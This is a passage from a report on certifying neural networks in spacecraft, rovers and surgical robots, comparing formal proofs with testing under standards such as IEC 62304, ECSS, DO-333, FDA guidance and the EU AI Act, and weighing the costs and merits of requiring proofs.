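Agogino and colleagues are more positive about formal methods than the other documents on learned components are. They include formal methods in the minimum evidence for certification and apply them to requirements as well as networks. One use is to check that a set of requirements is realisable, meaning that for every situation the environment can produce, some behaviour satisfies all of them. This check could have found the conflict between the CubeSat's target and Sun requirements before anyone trained a network, and it takes little computation because it doesn't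 involve the network's weights.

They acknowledge that size and complexity limit formal verification of large networks, and suggest replacing the network with a statistical summary and proving properties of the rest of the system. For example, suppose tests show that a rover's camera network mistakes sand for rock 2% of the time. A model checker can use that error rate and the rover's driving rules to calculate how likely the rover is to enter sand. This avoids the problem of size, but the calculated risk will be wrong if the real error rate on Mars is 10%.

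The report covers only networks trained on labelled examples, which excludes policies trained by reinforcement learning, such as the ones for docking and tissue retraction. It also leaves open how much evidence is sufficient, so a developer who supplies a proof doesn't know how much other evidence it could replace.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, has a similar gap. It explains how to choose and apply formal methods to show that a network is robust, so a developer can cite it as evidence that the approach is recognised. But its use is voluntary, and it can't require a regulator to accept fewer tests.

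### Surgery: measured performance

FDA guidance isn't legally binding, but manufacturers normally follow it. A draft from January 2025 covers AI-enabled devices over their whole life and focuses on data, measured performance and monitoring after sale. Under separate guidance, finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe in advance how it plans to modify a network, for example by retraining it on new data, and which tests each new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those versions without a new submission.

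Neither document asks for a proof, but one would fit naturally in such a plan. The developers of a tissue-retraction policy could commit to releasing a retrained version only if a verifier proved all 11 of its movement limits. This would give the FDA a clear, repeatable condition. The manufacturer would still have to run the agreed performance tests, because a policy that never moves would also satisfy every limit.

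IEC 80601-2-77, the standard for robotically assisted surgical equipment, covers the robot's safety as electrical equipment. For software, it builds on a general standard for medical electrical equipment, which refers to IEC 62304. Clause 5.7.1 of IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to run tests that cover all the software requirements, with defined inputs, expected outcomes and pass criteria. Clause 5.7.3 requires retesting after changes. Manufacturers choose their own development methods and may add a proof, but they must still run these tests.

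The EU AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as is usual for surgical robots. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand. An upper limit on the failure rate, estimated from repeated trials, fits that wording better than a proof does, although a manufacturer could submit both. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers have even less legal reason to invest in new kinds of evidence about robustness.

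### The cost of proof when every test remains

If a proof doesn't replace any tests, a project has to pay for both. None of the documents in the table gives the cost of a network proof. The docking results include hours of computing, but not the time people spent writing the conditions and simplifying the policy. The clearest labour figure among the cases described earlier is the 12 person-weeks spent modelling part of the Remote Agent, which contained no neural network.

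An invented example shows how much depends on credit. Suppose a team spends 12 weeks writing properties and getting a verifier accredited. Each version of the network then takes half a week to verify. If regulators accept the proof in place of two weeks of testing per version, then after $n$ versions the team has saved

$$2n - (12 + 0.5n) = 1.5n - 12 \text{ weeks}$$

It breaks even at the eighth version and gains from then on. Without credit, it has spent 16 weeks by then and saved nothing. The only return is finding any faults that the tests would have missed, which may be very valuable, but a project manager can't put that value in a schedule.

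After a network is retrained, neither proofs nor tests of the old weights apply to the new ones, although retraining is often described as a special problem for proofs. NASA requires regression tests after changes (clause 4.5.11) and acceptance tests for uplinked data that affect how software behaves (clause 4.5.13), which would include new weights for a rover's network. For a small policy, repeating a proof may well take less effort than repeating the tests, because the properties stay the same and the verifier can run overnight, whereas tests on flight hardware can take weeks, as they did for Deep Space 1. Frequent retraining would therefore favor proof if standards and regulators gave credit for it.

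Small changes to a finished network can invalidate a proof, just as retraining can. Engineers often store weights with fewer digits so that a network fits on a flight computer, and ECSS advises that the altered model can go through all the tests again (clause 6.4.3.1.4). Suppose a network's output is 0.497 times an input between 0 and 1. An engineer can prove that the output never exceeds 0.498. If the flight computer stores weights in steps of 1/128, it rounds 0.497 to 0.5, and an input of 1 then produces an output above the proven limit.

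The greater risk in repeating a proof is that it may fail. Nearly all the colonoscopy policies that researchers checked with a verifier violated at least one property, so a team can't assume that a retrained policy will satisfy the properties its predecessor did. A team that runs a verifier voluntarily may find a counterexample shortly before launch, after the network has passed every required test. The team then has to fix the fault or justify flying with it. Skipping the verifier avoids this delay, so the present rules give managers some reason not to run it.

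### Should regulators require proof?

A general requirement for proof would exclude most of the networks that developers now want to use, including those in SRT-H. Some of the excluded systems would be safe enough without a proof. For example, JPL's MLNav improved path planning in simulation while a conventional program still made the final safety check. Requiring a proof about its network would have prevented this gain without making the rover safer.

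Delay can also harm patients. Suppose surgeons seriously injure one patient in 300 during some procedure, and a robot would injure one in 600. If hospitals perform 100,000 such operations a year, each year of waiting for a proof means about 167 more serious injuries. This argument against waiting is strong if the robot's injury rate is known. But to show a rate below one in 600, its developers would need about 1,800 operations without a serious injury, so they can't assume the benefit when they ask for permission to start.

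A badly designed proof requirement might not improve safety. Developers could satisfy it by proving an easy property, such as that a label doesn't change when an image gets very slightly brighter. They might also choose a smaller or specially trained network that is easier to verify but makes more mistakes, as happened with the image classifiers in certified training.

These objections are much weaker for small policies with simple limits. A verifier can often determine whether a policy like the one for tissue retraction ever commands a movement towards the spine. A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence on this before a trial with patients. The developers could respond with a proof about the network or with a filter that blocks the command, as long as they also proved the filter correct.

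Regulators could also give credit for proofs without requiring them, as DO-333 does for conventional code. A developer with a suitable network could then replace some tests with a proof. However, those tests might have caught a wrong assumption about, for example, how strong a thruster is or how far tissue moves. To reduce this risk, regulators could limit the credit to tests for bad decisions by the network itself and keep every test of the hardware.

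Waiting for formal methods to mature also has a drawback. ECSS advises care until the methods are more widespread, but project teams have little reason to use them while a proof earns no credit, and regulators can't learn how far to trust such proofs if nobody submits them.
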